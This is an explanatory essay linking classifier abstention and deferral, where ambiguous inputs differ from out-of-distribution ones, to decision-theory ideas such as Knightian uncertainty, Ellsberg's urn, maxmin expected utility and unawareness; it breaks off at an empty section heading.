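# Knightian uncertainty and the two reasons for a classifier to abstain: ambiguous inputs and unknown unknowns

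## Why might a classifier abstain or defer?

A classifier assigns an input one label from a fixed list. The input might be a photograph, a medical scan or a row of sensor readings, and the labels might be "cancer" and "no cancer", or the digits 0 to 9. Developers usually train a classifier on examples that people have already labeled. An algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers match most of those labels. The standard theory assumes that the examples are drawn independently from a single probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels, called the training distribution. Nobody knows this distribution in full, and the theory's guarantees hold only for later inputs that also come from it.

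A plain classifier always returns one of its labels, so one trained on handwritten digits will return a digit even for a photograph of a shoe. Part of the reason is the softmax function, the last step of most neural-network classifiers. The network computes a score for each label, which can be any number. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The outputs are positive and add up to one, like probabilities, and engineers often read the largest as the classifier's confidence. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025), a survey of the field, lists this "softmax response" as a widely used confidence measure. But the outputs for the listed labels add up to one whatever the input is, which leaves no share for "none of these". *Softmax is not Enough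 (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) cites several warnings from earlier papers on this point, including one that softmax output cannot identify inputs far from the training data.

Where a wrong answer could do harm, engineers add a supervisor, a component that decides whether the classifier's answer on a given input may be used. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car whose supervisor disengages the autopilot when the scene looks too uncertain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to build a supervisor. It can screen inputs before they reach the classifier, it can inspect the classifier's output, or developers can merge it with the classifier by adding "reject" to the list of labels.

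A supervisor can let a wrong answer through or block a right one. Developers therefore track both the accuracy of the answers that get through and the coverage, which is the share of inputs that receive an answer. Raising one tends to lower the other. A supervisor that blocks every answer lets no errors through, but it is useless because its coverage is zero.

A classifier that abstains gives no label, which Schuster (2025), in *Abstaining machine learning*, connects with the philosophy of neutrality. A classifier that defers passes the input to someone or something else, usually a human expert. Ruggieri and Pugnana write an abstaining system as a choice between the classifier's answer and nothing, and a deferring system as a choice between the classifier's answer and the expert's. Experts also make mistakes and their time costs money, so an input on which the classifier does badly is worth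 deferring only if the expert is likely to do better. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes deferral as a routing or escalation decision that takes the expert's performance into account.

Breast cancer screening has examples of both abstaining and deferring. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed a system that handles high-certainty scans automatically and refers the others to a radiologist. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a study of more than 460,000 women in the German screening programme. It used software that labelled a scan "normal" or "suspicious" when it was confident and otherwise made no prediction. Abstaining and deferring differ little in practice there, because radiologists are already at work in the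 programme. They differ much more in a fast-moving car, where there may be no one ready to take over.

### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

There are at least two different reasons to distrust a classifier's answer, and one is that the input itself may be ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues call an input *x* truly ambiguous if and only if P(*c* | *x*), the ground-truth probability that *x* belongs to class *c*, is above zero for at least two classes. Suppose a handwritten squiggle looks halfway between a 4 and a 9, and people who write exactly this squiggle mean 4 six times in ten and 9 the other four. Then P(4 | *x*) is 0.6 and P(9 | *x*) is 0.4, and even a reader who knows these probabilities exactly can be right at most 60% of the time from the squiggle alone.

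Taken literally, the definition includes even an input with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, though few people would want a supervisor to stop for it. In practice, the degree of ambiguity matters more than whether there is any.

Ambiguity in this sense is a property of the classification problem, not of any particular classifier. A classifier can be uncertain about an input that any competent person would label at once. Weiss and colleagues ran an ordinary classifier on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and inspected the 300 images for which the softmax output was most evenly spread. They judged only 18 to be potentially ambiguous. Some of the rest were so malformed that no label was right, and others were plain digits about which the classifier was still uncertain. Since they relied only on their own visual judgment, 18 in 300 is a poor estimate,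 but the mismatch is large enough to show that a classifier's uncertainty does not imply an ambiguous input.

The other reason to abstain is that an input is unfamiliar, meaning that the training data represent it poorly. The technical literature calls such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD). There is no agreed cut-off for "poorly", and the same scan may be unfamiliar to one hospital's classifier and routine for another's. An unfamiliar input can still have a single, obvious label. A stop sign covered in snow is still clearly a stop sign, even if every sign in the training set was clean. An input can also be both ambiguous and unfamiliar. Weiss and colleagues also set apart invalid inputs, which have no true label, like the shoe among the digits.

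Machine-learning researchers usually call uncertainty about ambiguous inputs aleatoric and uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs epistemic, two terms from statistics. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much training data there is, given the features observed. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more or better data could reduce. *JUCAL* (2026) separates the two by noting that anyone who knew the exact label probabilities for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several labels remained possible.

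Both definitions are qualified. Aleatoric uncertainty is fixed only "given the features observed", and a further measurement, such as a second scan from another angle, may reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty can be reduced with "more or better" data, but sometimes more data from the same source do not help. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a toy case that has two types of input, A and B. Labels for type A are fair coin flips. Every type B input has the same label, which a single hidden coin flip settled in advance. If all the training data are of type A, a million more type A examples do not reduce the uncertainty about type B, whereas one type B example removes it entirely.

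The border between the two kinds of uncertainty is also disputed. Some errors arise because the developers chose too simple a type of model, such as one that can draw only straight boundaries between classes. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes two schools of thought about such error. One counts it as aleatoric, because no amount of data would remove it within that type of model. The other does not, because a better type of model would remove it.

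### The ultrasound example

Weiss and colleagues use an imagined medical system to illustrate why the reason for doubt might matter. The system decides from ultrasound images whether a patient has a particular type of cancer.

A classifier trained on images with hardly any implants may mistake an implant for something relevant to cancer. If the supervisor can recognise the image as unfamiliar, it can defer to a human expert, who is not confused by the implant. The developers can then add the expert's label to the training data, which helps fill the gap that led to the referral.

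Something similar happens in hospitals. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* studies software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The software works well on the general population but less well on neurosurgical patients with implanted devices such as shunts and pressure probes, mainly, according to the study, because metal produces artefacts in the image. This doesn't exactly match the imagined case, since an artefact can also hide information a radiologist needs, so such a scan might be both unfamiliar and ambiguous.

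Now suppose the image is of a familiar kind but does not contain enough information to determine whether the patient has cancer. By the definition of ambiguity, an expert who sees only the same image cannot tell either. The system can usefully report a probability, which the patient can consider when deciding on further tests or treatment. According to Weiss and colleagues, such a probability deserves trust only if the input resembles the training data.

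*Thyroid nodule and lymph node metastasis assessment from ultrasound images* describes a model that outputs diagnostic probabilities, flags cases that score between, for example, 0.4 and 0.6, and can suggest additional imaging views. Extra views are a sensible remedy when an image lacks information. But a score of 0.5 does not establish that the image lacks information, because an unfamiliar image might produce the same score. An unfamiliar image might just as easily score 0.95 and not be flagged.

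Finally, someone might give the system an image that is not an ultrasound. Any probability of cancer would be meaningless, so the system should raise an alert instead of making a prediction.

This thought experiment assumes a supervisor that can tell the situations apart, an ability Weiss and colleagues later tested in 16 real supervisors. Still, a single "uncertain" light on the console seems unlikely to lead to the right response each time.

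### An old split

Engineers separated the two reasons for abstaining long before neural networks became common. In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer because its best guess is too likely to be wrong. In 1993, Dubuisson and Masson, writing about systems with incomplete knowledge of the possible classes, distinguished this "ambiguity rejection" from "distance rejection". *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition* (Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier, 1999) states both rules compactly.

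In ambiguity rejection, a wrong label carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a penalty of C. The expected penalty for answering is one minus the probability of the most likely class, so the system should abstain when that probability is below 1 − C. Distance rejection abstains when the density of the data around the input is below a threshold. This density measures how often the known classes, taken together, produce inputs like this one. Boatas and colleagues set C to 0.3, so that a class needed a probability above 0.7, and set the density threshold to 0.02.

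They state that the first rule cannot detect unknown classes, as an example shows. Suppose two equally common classes each have a single measurement that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for one class and 2 for the other. At a measurement of 1, midway between them, each class has probability 0.5 and the density is about 0.24. With the thresholds above, ambiguity rejection applies but distance rejection does not. At a measurement of 10, the density is below 10⁻¹⁴, so neither class produces such values in practice. Yet the class centred on 2 is about 66 million times more likely than the other, so its calculated probability is almost exactly 1 and a system with only the ambiguity rule would choose it rather than abstain.

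Such inputs can come from gaps in the data, as with the catalytic converters. Boatas and colleagues had data for a fresh converter and for one aged to the legal emission limit, but none in between, because ageing a converter on an engine bench is slow and expensive. Most converters on the road would fall between the two. Plain distance rejection could mark these as unknown but could not tell a half-aged converter from one worse than the legal limit, so the researchers added separate rejection zones on either side of the "bad" class. They had not yet measured how often the method would raise false alarms.

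Hendrickx and colleagues keep the term "ambiguity rejection" and call the other kind "novelty rejection". They derive the pair from a standard formula that splits a model's expected squared error on an input into a sum of three parts. Noise is the spread of the true answers. Bias is the systematic error of the type of model, averaged over the training sets it might have had. Variance is how much the prediction would change with a different training set. They match high noise or high bias with ambiguity rejection, and high variance with novelty rejection. Their "ambiguity rejection" therefore covers more than ambiguous inputs, since a model limited to straight boundaries can have high bias on inputs with only one possible label. They also call the two scenarios mutually exclusive, which seems too strong, because noise and variance can both be large for the same input.

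Their main example of novelty is a classifier of sleep stages trained only on adults. It was right 77.7% of the time on adults and 66.8% on children. A supervisor that looked for outliers rejected the predictions for most children. This avoided many errors, but since about two-thirds of the classifier's answers on children were correct, the supervisor presumably rejected many correct answers too. An unfamiliar input is a reason to stop relying on a classifier's track record, but the classifier's answer may still be correct.

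Ambiguity rejection works from the probabilities of the labels, while novelty rejection responds to a lack of data for estimating them. This closely resembles the distinction economists have drawn since Frank Knight's work in the 1920s between risk, where the probabilities can be measured, and uncertainty, where they cannot. The terms are easy to confuse, because decision theorists use "ambiguity" for *unknown* probabilities, whereas the probabilities of an ambiguous input may be known. Does the economists' distinction explain the two reasons to abstain, or does it only resemble them?

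## What do risk, ambiguity and Knightian uncertainty mean in decision theory?

The American economist Frank Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits. Under perfect competition, rival firms should bid prices down and wages up until nothing is left for the owner. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) argued that chance alone does not change this result. Some champagne bottles burst, but the share that bursts is nearly constant, so a producer can treat the loss as a fixed cost and pass it on to customers. Nobody can predict which house will burn down, but an insurer that covers thousands of houses can charge each owner a steady premium to cover the losses. Profit therefore had to come from uncertainty that firms cannot convert into a cost.

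### Knight's three kinds of probability

Knight sorted probability judgements by how people arrive at them. The chance of rolling a six with a perfect die can be calculated, and he thought it would be ridiculous to roll the die a few hundred thousand times to check. He called this *a priori* probability, which requires cases that are identical apart from truly random factors.

Statistical probability comes from counting. Insurers cannot calculate from first principles what share of houses will burn next year, so they rely on records of past fires. Houses differ in ways that rolls of a die do not, so the estimate depends on which houses the insurer groups together. Insurers keep splitting their groups to make the members more alike, but the houses in a group are never as alike as rolls of a die.

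The third kind is an estimate, for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Knight's example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory, who measures what can be measured and forms an opinion about how the expansion will turn out. Nobody can calculate the probability that this opinion is wrong, as one could for a die. Nor can anyone derive it from past decisions, because too few are similar enough to tabulate.

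Knight admitted that statistics and estimates differ by degree. Nothing is absolutely unique, so anyone with a loose enough idea of similarity can form a class of cases. The manufacturer could look up how many past factory extensions succeeded, though Knight found it hard to imagine anyone relying on the answer. A more promising method is to group decisions by who made them and ask how often this manufacturer's judgements have been right, much as developers judge a classifier by its record. Knight thought people do this all the time, and that businesses depend on it when they choose managers.

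Knight also accepted that people attach numbers to their estimates. The manufacturer may feel 70% sure of success, and that confidence will affect what the manufacturer does next. But Knight insisted that such a number only has the form of a probability, and that it is "fatally misleading" to treat it as an objective chance of being right.

In the following chapter Knight names the two conditions, "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot, and discusses how to cope with them. He describes two fundamental methods. The first is to group many cases so that the errors partly cancel out. This works best for a priority probability and less well for statistical probability, but he thought that even estimates become somewhat more regular when many are grouped. The second is specialization, or passing uncertain decisions to the people best suited or best placed to handle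 them. Knight also mentions better prediction, more control over the future, spreading a loss over many people, and choosing activities that involve less uncertainty. Deferring a classifier's decision to an expert is a form of specialization, and abstaining has something in common with staying out of an uncertain line of business.

Knight did not think the distinction mattered for an isolated decision. Suppose a man knows only that an urn holds both red and black balls. If he had to bet on the colour of a ball drawn from it, according to Knight, he would have to act as though the chances were equal, just as he would if he knew that half the balls were red.

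John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year. He treated probability as the degree of belief that a body of evidence justifies in a conclusion (Zappia, 2022, *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics*). Keynes denied that this degree is always a number. He thought that sometimes a person can say only that one conclusion is more probable than another, and sometimes can't compare their probabilities at all.

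Keynes also separated the probability of a conclusion from the *weight* of the evidence for it, which is roughly how much relevant evidence there is. Someone who has seen 5 red balls in 10 draws and someone who has seen 500 in 1,000 might both put the chance of red at one half, but the second has far more evidence. New evidence adds weight whether it raises the probability, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Keynes thought it plausible that decisions should depend on weight as well as probability, but he was unsure how. In Knight's urn example, weight distinguishes a bettor who has counted equal numbers of both colours from one who knows nothing about the proportions.

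### Unmeasurable probabilities or unlisted outcomes?

Economists still disagree about what Knight meant by uncertainty. The usual reading is that people know the probabilities of the outcomes under risk but not under uncertainty. Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, call this reading "flat-out wrong". They also criticize a later reading, which takes uncertainty to mean situations where insurance markets fail because customers know more than the insurer or become careless once insured.

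Langlois and Cosgel argue that Knight's uncertainty arises because people cannot list the possible outcomes. They point out that, for Knight, profit vanishes only if people know every alternative possibility and its probability. They contrast this uncertainty with the market for used cars, where the seller often knows better than the buyer whether a car is a "lemon". Buyer and seller have different information, but they agree that some cars are lemons and agree on what the word means. Under Knight's uncertainty, people have not settled the categories, so a decision-maker must judge what might happen before judging how likely it is.

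Knight's text supports this only in part. The "instances" that he says nobody can classify seem to be cases, such as rolls of a die, houses or factory extensions, rather than outcomes. His manufacturer can easily list the outcomes, success and failure, but has no set of similar extensions to count. When Knight mentions events that nobody expected at all, he adds them "for completeness" at the end of a list of other factors, which suggests that they are not central to his theory. It seems more accurate to say that Knightian uncertainty arises when a case is too unlike other cases for anyone to measure its probability. An outcome that nobody has thought of is an extreme example.

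People still use the term in both senses. Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, in *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, use "Knightian uncertainty" for unknown probabilities. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, note that some writers on entrepreneurship use it for possibilities that nobody has imagined, and some writers on machine learning do the same. The broad sense, uncertainty that nobody can measure as a probability, covers both.

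Another tradition rejects Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In a passage quoted in SUERF's *Radical uncertainty*, Milton Friedman wrote of the distinction, "I do not believe it is valid". He thought economists could treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event.

Friedman could draw on the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 described decisions in terms of *states* (ways the world might be), *consequences*, and *acts* that lead to a particular consequence in each state. Anyone who satisfies Savage's axioms for consistent choice behaves as though they assigned a single probability to every event and chose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the consequences' values, each multiplied by its probability.

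The probabilities are inferred from the choices. Suppose the manufacturer would rather win $100 if the factory extension succeeds than $100 if a fair coin lands heads. Then its probability of success is above one half. We can find the exact figure by replacing the coin with a wheel of fortune and adjusting the winning share of the wheel until the manufacturer is indifferent between the two bets. Zappia recounts that most economists and decision theorists quickly adopted this approach, which let them analyse uncertainty in the same way as risk.

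Knight already accepted that people put numbers on their estimates, so his disagreement with Savage's followers is narrower than it looks. Knight thought the manufacturer's 70% was different in kind from an insurer's 70%. Savage's followers can accept that the two numbers have different origins, but they deny that a rational person should bet on them differently.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, devised bets in which the difference between the two kinds of number does seem to matter. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Somebody draws one ball, and each of the four bets below pays $100 or nothing. The letter *b* stands for the number of black balls, which could be anything from 0 to 60.

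| Bet | Wins $100 if the ball is | Expected winnings | Lowest possible expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| B | black | $100 × *b*/90 | $0 (if *b* = 0) |
| C | red or yellow | $100 × (90 − *b*)/90 | $33.33 (if *b* = 60) |
| D | black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Most people choose A over B and D over C. Each choice looks sensible alone, but no single set of probabilities can justify both. If a person strictly prefers A to B, they must consider red more probable than black. But preferring D to C means they consider black or yellow more probable than red or yellow. Since yellow appears on both sides, they must then consider black more probable than red.

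These choices violate Savage's "sure-thing principle", under which people should ignore any state in which both options pay the same. A and B both pay nothing on yellow, and C and D both pay $100. On the other colors, C pays the same as A, and D pays the same as B, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people do not wish to follow Savage's axioms in such cases and their behaviour is "deliberate and orderly". He called the condition "ambiguity". In Ellsberg ambiguity, the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. The handwritten squiggle that is a 4 six times in ten is an ambiguous input, but a reader who knows that figure faces no Ellsberg ambiguity and is in a position more like that of someone betting on the red balls.

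In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule, *maxmin expected utility*, that allows the usual choices. Instead of one set of probabilities, the decision-maker considers a collection of them, C. The value of an act *f* is its expected utility under whichever member of the collection is worst for that act:

V(*f*) = min over *p* in C of E_p[*u*(*f*)]

Here *u* is the utility of a consequence and E_p is the average under the probabilities *p*. The decision-maker picks the act with the highest V. The last column of the table gives V for each act when the set C contains every possible mixture of black and yellow. The decision-maker therefore picks act A ($33.33) over act B ($0), and act D ($66.67) over act C ($33.33).

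A narrower collection can lead to the same choices. Suppose the decision-maker is confident that there are between 20 and 40 black balls. The worst case for B is then $22.22, still below A's $33.33, and the worst case for C is $55.56, still below D's $66.67. The rule recommends A and D whenever the collection includes at least one mixture with fewer than 30 black balls and one with more than 30. Someone who follows the rule does not believe in any single pessimistic mixture, because the worst case for B has the fewest black balls and the worst case for C has the most.

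Ellsberg's own rule was milder. He thought people "act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely" than their best estimate suggests. For example, someone might estimate that there are 30 black balls and give that estimate and the worst case equal weight. B is then worth $16.67 and C $50, so this person still prefers A to B and D to C.

### Is it rational to avoid unknown probabilities?

Savage meant his axioms as advice rather than as a description of what people do, so his defenders can reply that people who choose A and D are making a mistake, as people do in mental arithmetic.

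One argument for this view is that a player who follows maxmin can abandon a better plan for a worse one. Suppose a player wins $100 if the ball is yellow, and otherwise must bet on red or black. Planning to bet on red amounts to bet C and planning to bet on black amounts to bet D, so a player who follows maxmin plans to bet on black. Someone then draws a ball and truthfully announces that it is not yellow. The chance of black is now *b*/(30 + *b*), which could be as low as zero, and the chance of red is 30/(30 + *b*), which is at least one third. If the player revises each possible mixture to reflect this and applies maxmin again, they switch to red. They might even have paid not to hear the announcement. Someone with a single probability for each colour never switches, because they prefer black after the announcement exactly when they preferred it before.

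Supporters of maxmin can answer that a player who foresees the problem can stick to the plan or revise the set of probabilities differently. Either approach makes the rule less simple.

Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, made a different objection in 1961. Suppose an urn contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and the player may bet on either colour. If the player flips a fair coin to choose the colour, the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains. With 80 red balls, for instance, the player has an 80% chance of winning if the coin picks red and a 20% chance if it picks black, which averages to one half. The unknown urn is therefore no worse than one with 50 balls of each colour. The usual reply is that once the coin has landed, the player has a bet on one colour from an unknown urn, which is what they wanted to avoid. Whether the coin helps depends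 on whether the player judges the bet before or after the flip.

On the other side, Savage offered his axioms as maxims that a person would want to obey after thinking about them, not as conclusions derived from logic. If thoughtful people understand the sure-thing principle, see that their choices violate it and still refuse to change them, that weakens the case for the axioms. Savage himself was among those who violated them on problems of this kind.

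There is also a positive case for caution. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) separates the rankings a person can make with confidence from the choices they must make. With 10 black balls in the urn, A is better than B, and with 50 it is worse. Someone who considers both mixtures plausible has no settled ranking of A and B, which is different from having an inconsistent one. They must still choose, and one way is to go by the worst case. An optimist could go by the best case and be just as consistent with the evidence.

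The objection about plans seems the most serious, because it identifies a drawback that the player would recognise. It applies when the player makes several decisions in sequence and learns something new between them. For a single bet on a single urn, it is hard to see what someone who chooses A and D has done wrong.

### When every model may be wrong

A bettor facing Ellsberg's urn can list all 61 possible mixtures and knows that one of them is correct. Outside the laboratory, people usually have a few models of how the world works, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome, and they may doubt all of them.

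Aydogan and colleagues divide the uncertainty in such situations into three layers. *Risk* is uncertainty about the outcome within one model. *Model ambiguity* is uncertainty about which of the listed models is correct, and the ambiguity in Ellsberg's urn is of this kind. *Model misspecification* is the possibility that none of the listed models is correct. Suppose three engineers estimate a bridge's chance of failing this year at 1%, 2% and 5%. Even if the 2% estimate is right, nobody knows whether the bridge will fail, which is risk. Not knowing which engineer to believe is model ambiguity, and the possibility that all three are wrong is model misspecification.

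Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues propose a rule for the third layer. They call the models on the list *structured*, because each has some scientific or practical reason behind it. All other ways of assigning probabilities to the same states are *unstructured*. The decision-maker considers unstructured models too, but takes them less seriously the further they are from the list. In symbols, with Q for the list,

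V(*f*) = min over all *p* of { E_p[*u*(*f*)] + min over *q* in Q of *c*(*p*, *q*) }

The term *c*(*p*, *q*) penalizes the distance between *p* and a listed model *q*, and it is zero only when the two are the same. An imaginary opponent who wants to make the act look bad can choose any probabilities, but incurs the penalty if they are not on the list.

A common choice of penalty is λ times the relative entropy of *p* with respect to *q*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The more the decision-maker trusts the list, the larger λ (lambda) is. Suppose a bet is worth 100 units of utility if it wins and nothing if it loses, and the two listed models put the chance of winning at 40% and 60%. Maxmin over the list gives a value of 40. The new rule gives 38.8 with λ = 1,000, 29.1 with λ = 100, and 5.1 with λ = 10. At λ = 100, the opponent does best by lowering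 the chance of winning to about 20%, which reduces the expected utility to 19.7 and adds a penalty of about 9.5.

As λ grows without limit, the penalty makes every unlisted model irrelevant and the rule becomes maxmin over the list. Maxmin is thus the special case of someone who is cautious about which model is right but unconcerned that all of them may be wrong. In the example, the bet can be worth nearly as much as under maxmin or hardly anything, depending on λ, and the rule provides no way to choose the appropriate value.

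Aydogan and colleagues tested whether people treat these layers differently. They asked 125 students at Bocconi University in Italy to value bets on the colour of a card, where a correct bet paid €20. The students chose their own colour, so they had no reason to fear that someone had stacked a deck against them.

For the main comparisons, the card came from a deck that was itself drawn from a pile of decks. In one version the decks were either all red or all black, and in another they were either 25% or 75% black. The piles differed in what the students knew about them:

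- **Risk:** the pile had equal numbers of the two types of deck.
- **Model ambiguity:** the pile had the same two types in unknown proportions.
- **Model misspecification:** the two types made up at least half of the pile, again in unknown proportions, and the rest might include decks of any other composition.

For each bet, the students chose twelve times between the bet and a sure amount, which ranged from nothing to €20. The amount at which they switched showed roughly what the bet was worth to them. Since they could pick either colour and had no information favouring one, the expected payoff was €10 for every bet, and a follower of Savage would value all the piles equally.

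On average, the students gave up 8.4% of the expected payoff to avoid model ambiguity and a further 5.3% to avoid misspecification. When both were measured in one step, the students gave up 10.5% rather than the sum of 13.7%, apparently because the averages use slightly different sets of valid answers. Roughly one student in five treated the piles the same, as expected utility predicts.

The results could reflect confusion rather than caution. With the 25% and 75% decks, the students valued even the pile with known proportions €1.40 less than a single deck that was half black, although the chance of winning was the same. Describing the bet in two steps was enough to make them value it less. The researchers allowed for this by comparing the two-step bets with one another, but the third pile was also the hardest to understand.

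They therefore repeated the experiment with 84 people at an international congress of actuaries, who calculate risks for a living. A correct bet was now worth €200, though only one participant in ten was paid. On average, the actuaries did not mind the two steps, but they gave up 13.1% of the expected payoff to avoid the two extra layers. In an online experiment with 740 people, each of whom saw only one of the three kinds of pile, the figure was 11.2%. The dislike of unknown probabilities seems to persist despite training and a change of method.

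Here too, any participant could have used Raiffa's method of flipping a coin to choose a colour, and had an even chance of winning from every pile. The money they gave up therefore did not buy better odds than they could have had for free.

### Possibilities missing from the list

The participants did not know how many cards were black, but they knew that every card was black or red, so no other color was possible. The misspecification rule also assumes that the possible states are known, because the imaginary opponent can change the probabilities of the states but cannot add a state. With relative entropy as the penalty, the opponent cannot even give a positive probability to an event that every listed model rules out, because the penalty would be infinite.

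Faulkner and colleagues use roulette to illustrate what is missing. A European wheel has 37 pockets, numbered 0 to 36, and an American wheel has an extra pocket, 00. Suppose a player who has only heard of European wheels sits down at an American one. The player's list of possible results does not include 00.

Another player may know about American wheels but wrongly believe that this one is European, and so rule out 00. Europeans likewise ruled out black swans until Dutch sailors saw some in Australia in the late 17th century. In a probability model, such a possibility is on the list with a probability of zero. A player who has never heard of 00 does not have it on the list and cannot assign it any probability, even zero. Decision theorists call this unawareness, and the missing possibility is an unknown unknown. Faulkner and colleagues use that phrase more narrowly, for a question that a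 person has not thought to ask. In their terms, 00 is an unimagined answer to a question the player has asked, which is where the ball will land.

Savage's framework does not allow for unawareness, because the list of states must be complete before the analysis begins and their probabilities must add up to one. If the unaware player gives each of the 37 numbers a probability of 1/37, no probability is left for 00. Every probability distribution in a maxmin set also leaves none for 00.

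One remedy is to add a state called "something else" and give it a probability of, say, 5%. This acknowledges that the list of states may be incomplete, and it may encourage people to keep some money in reserve. But an act in Savage's sense must have a definite consequence in every state, and nobody can say what a new factory will earn if "something else" happens. The decision-maker can guess, but with even less basis than for the 5%.

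A separate problem is how to revise beliefs once a new possibility comes to light. Ordinary Bayesian updating deals with the opposite case, in which evidence rules out some states. Their probabilities drop to zero, and the rest grow in proportion until they add up to one. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed "reverse Bayesianism" for situations in which the list of states grows. The new state receives some probability, and the probabilities of the old states shrink in proportion, so a state that was twice as likely as another before the discovery is still twice as likely afterwards.

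Suppose the roulette player finds out about 00 and gives it a probability *x*. The probability of each other number then falls from 1/37 to (1 − *x*)/37. If *x* is 1/38, every other number also has probability 1/38, which is correct for a fair American wheel.

Keeping the old ratios is less convincing when the new possibility affects the relative chances of the old ones. Suppose an observer gives each of two candidates an even chance of winning an election, then discovers a third name on the ballot. If the third candidate will take votes mainly from the first, the second should become the favourite, which changes the ratio between the original two. A defender of the rule can reply that the observer has learned two things, that a third candidate exists and whose votes that candidate will take, and that the rule applies only to the first, although in practice people often learn both at once.

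Reverse Bayesianism also does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. For a roulette wheel, symmetry sets that probability at 1/38, but a doctor who has just heard of a new disease has no such symmetry to use.

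## Is an input with several correct labels a case of risk or of uncertainty?

An ambiguous input has several possible labels, but all of them are already on the classifier's list, so unawareness does not arise. The input is a case of risk if someone knows how probable each label is, as with the handwritten squiggle, and involves Ellsberg ambiguity if no one does.

Ellsberg ambiguity can also occur without an ambiguous input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, ask whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". The word has one correct translation, "head", so it is not an ambiguous input. But a reader who knows no Swahili can list both answers and has no basis for giving either a probability. That reader may feel as unsure as someone waiting for a coin to land, but could find the answer in a dictionary.

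### One photograph, three sets of records

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and someone gives it a blurred picture of a small furry animal. The training data might contain 1,000 nearly identical pictures, 500 of cats and 500 of dogs, all correctly labelled by the animals' owners. Or it might contain only two, one of a cat and one of a dog, or none at all.

A standard calculation starts by treating every possible share of cats, from 0% to 100%, as equally plausible. After *c* cats and *d* dogs, the estimated chance that the next animal is a cat is (*c* + 1)/(*c* + *d* + 2). The calculation also gives a range that contains the true share with 95% probability.

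| Labels on similar pictures | Estimated chance of a cat | 95% range for the share of cats | Estimate after one more cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 cats, 500 dogs | 50% | 47% to 53% | 50.05% |
| 1 cat, 1 dog | 50% | 9% to 91% | 60% |
| none | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% | 67% |

With 1,000 labels, the 50% is what Knight called a statistical probability, so the picture is a case of risk. The classifier will be wrong about half the time on such pictures, but anyone can predict that error rate and plan for it, as an insurer plans for fires.

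With two labels, the estimate is the same but has almost no support. In Keynes's terms, the evidence has little weight. The owners' labels are correct, so such a picture can show either animal, and the input is certainly ambiguous. But cats might account for one in ten of these pictures or nine in ten, and not knowing this proportion is Ellsberg ambiguity.

With no labels, there is no observed frequency, so the 50% comes entirely from the starting assumption. Someone who began by assuming that most small furry animals are cats would get a different figure, and we could not tell from the data which figure was better.

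An input with two correct labels is easy to overlook if a supervisor sorts doubtful inputs into only two groups, ambiguous and unfamiliar. Calling the picture ambiguous suggests that the system can report "50% cat" and leave the decision to the user. Calling it unfamiliar suggests that the classifier has no relevant examples, although it has two correctly labelled ones and needs only more like them. Similarly, the ultrasound system that Weiss and colleagues imagine has no response for a rare kind of image that also lacks information.

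The technical vocabulary can describe this middle case, since an input can have high aleatoric and high epistemic uncertainty at once. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the term "approximation uncertainty" for doubt about how close a trained classifier is to the best one of its type, which more training data would reduce. They also point out that averaging over a coin's possible biases hides the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty, because the result is one half both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin about which nothing is known. Someone deciding whether to collect more labels needs to know which case applies, though a follower of Savage might reply that one half is all anyone needs for a single bet.

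Real data is messier than this example, because few photographs have a thousand near copies. A classifier has to estimate the chance of a cat from pictures that resemble the new one in some respects and differ in others. Deciding which pictures are similar enough is the same problem Knight's insurers have when they group houses. There is also no particular number of labels at which uncertainty becomes risk.

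### Counting labels in real datasets

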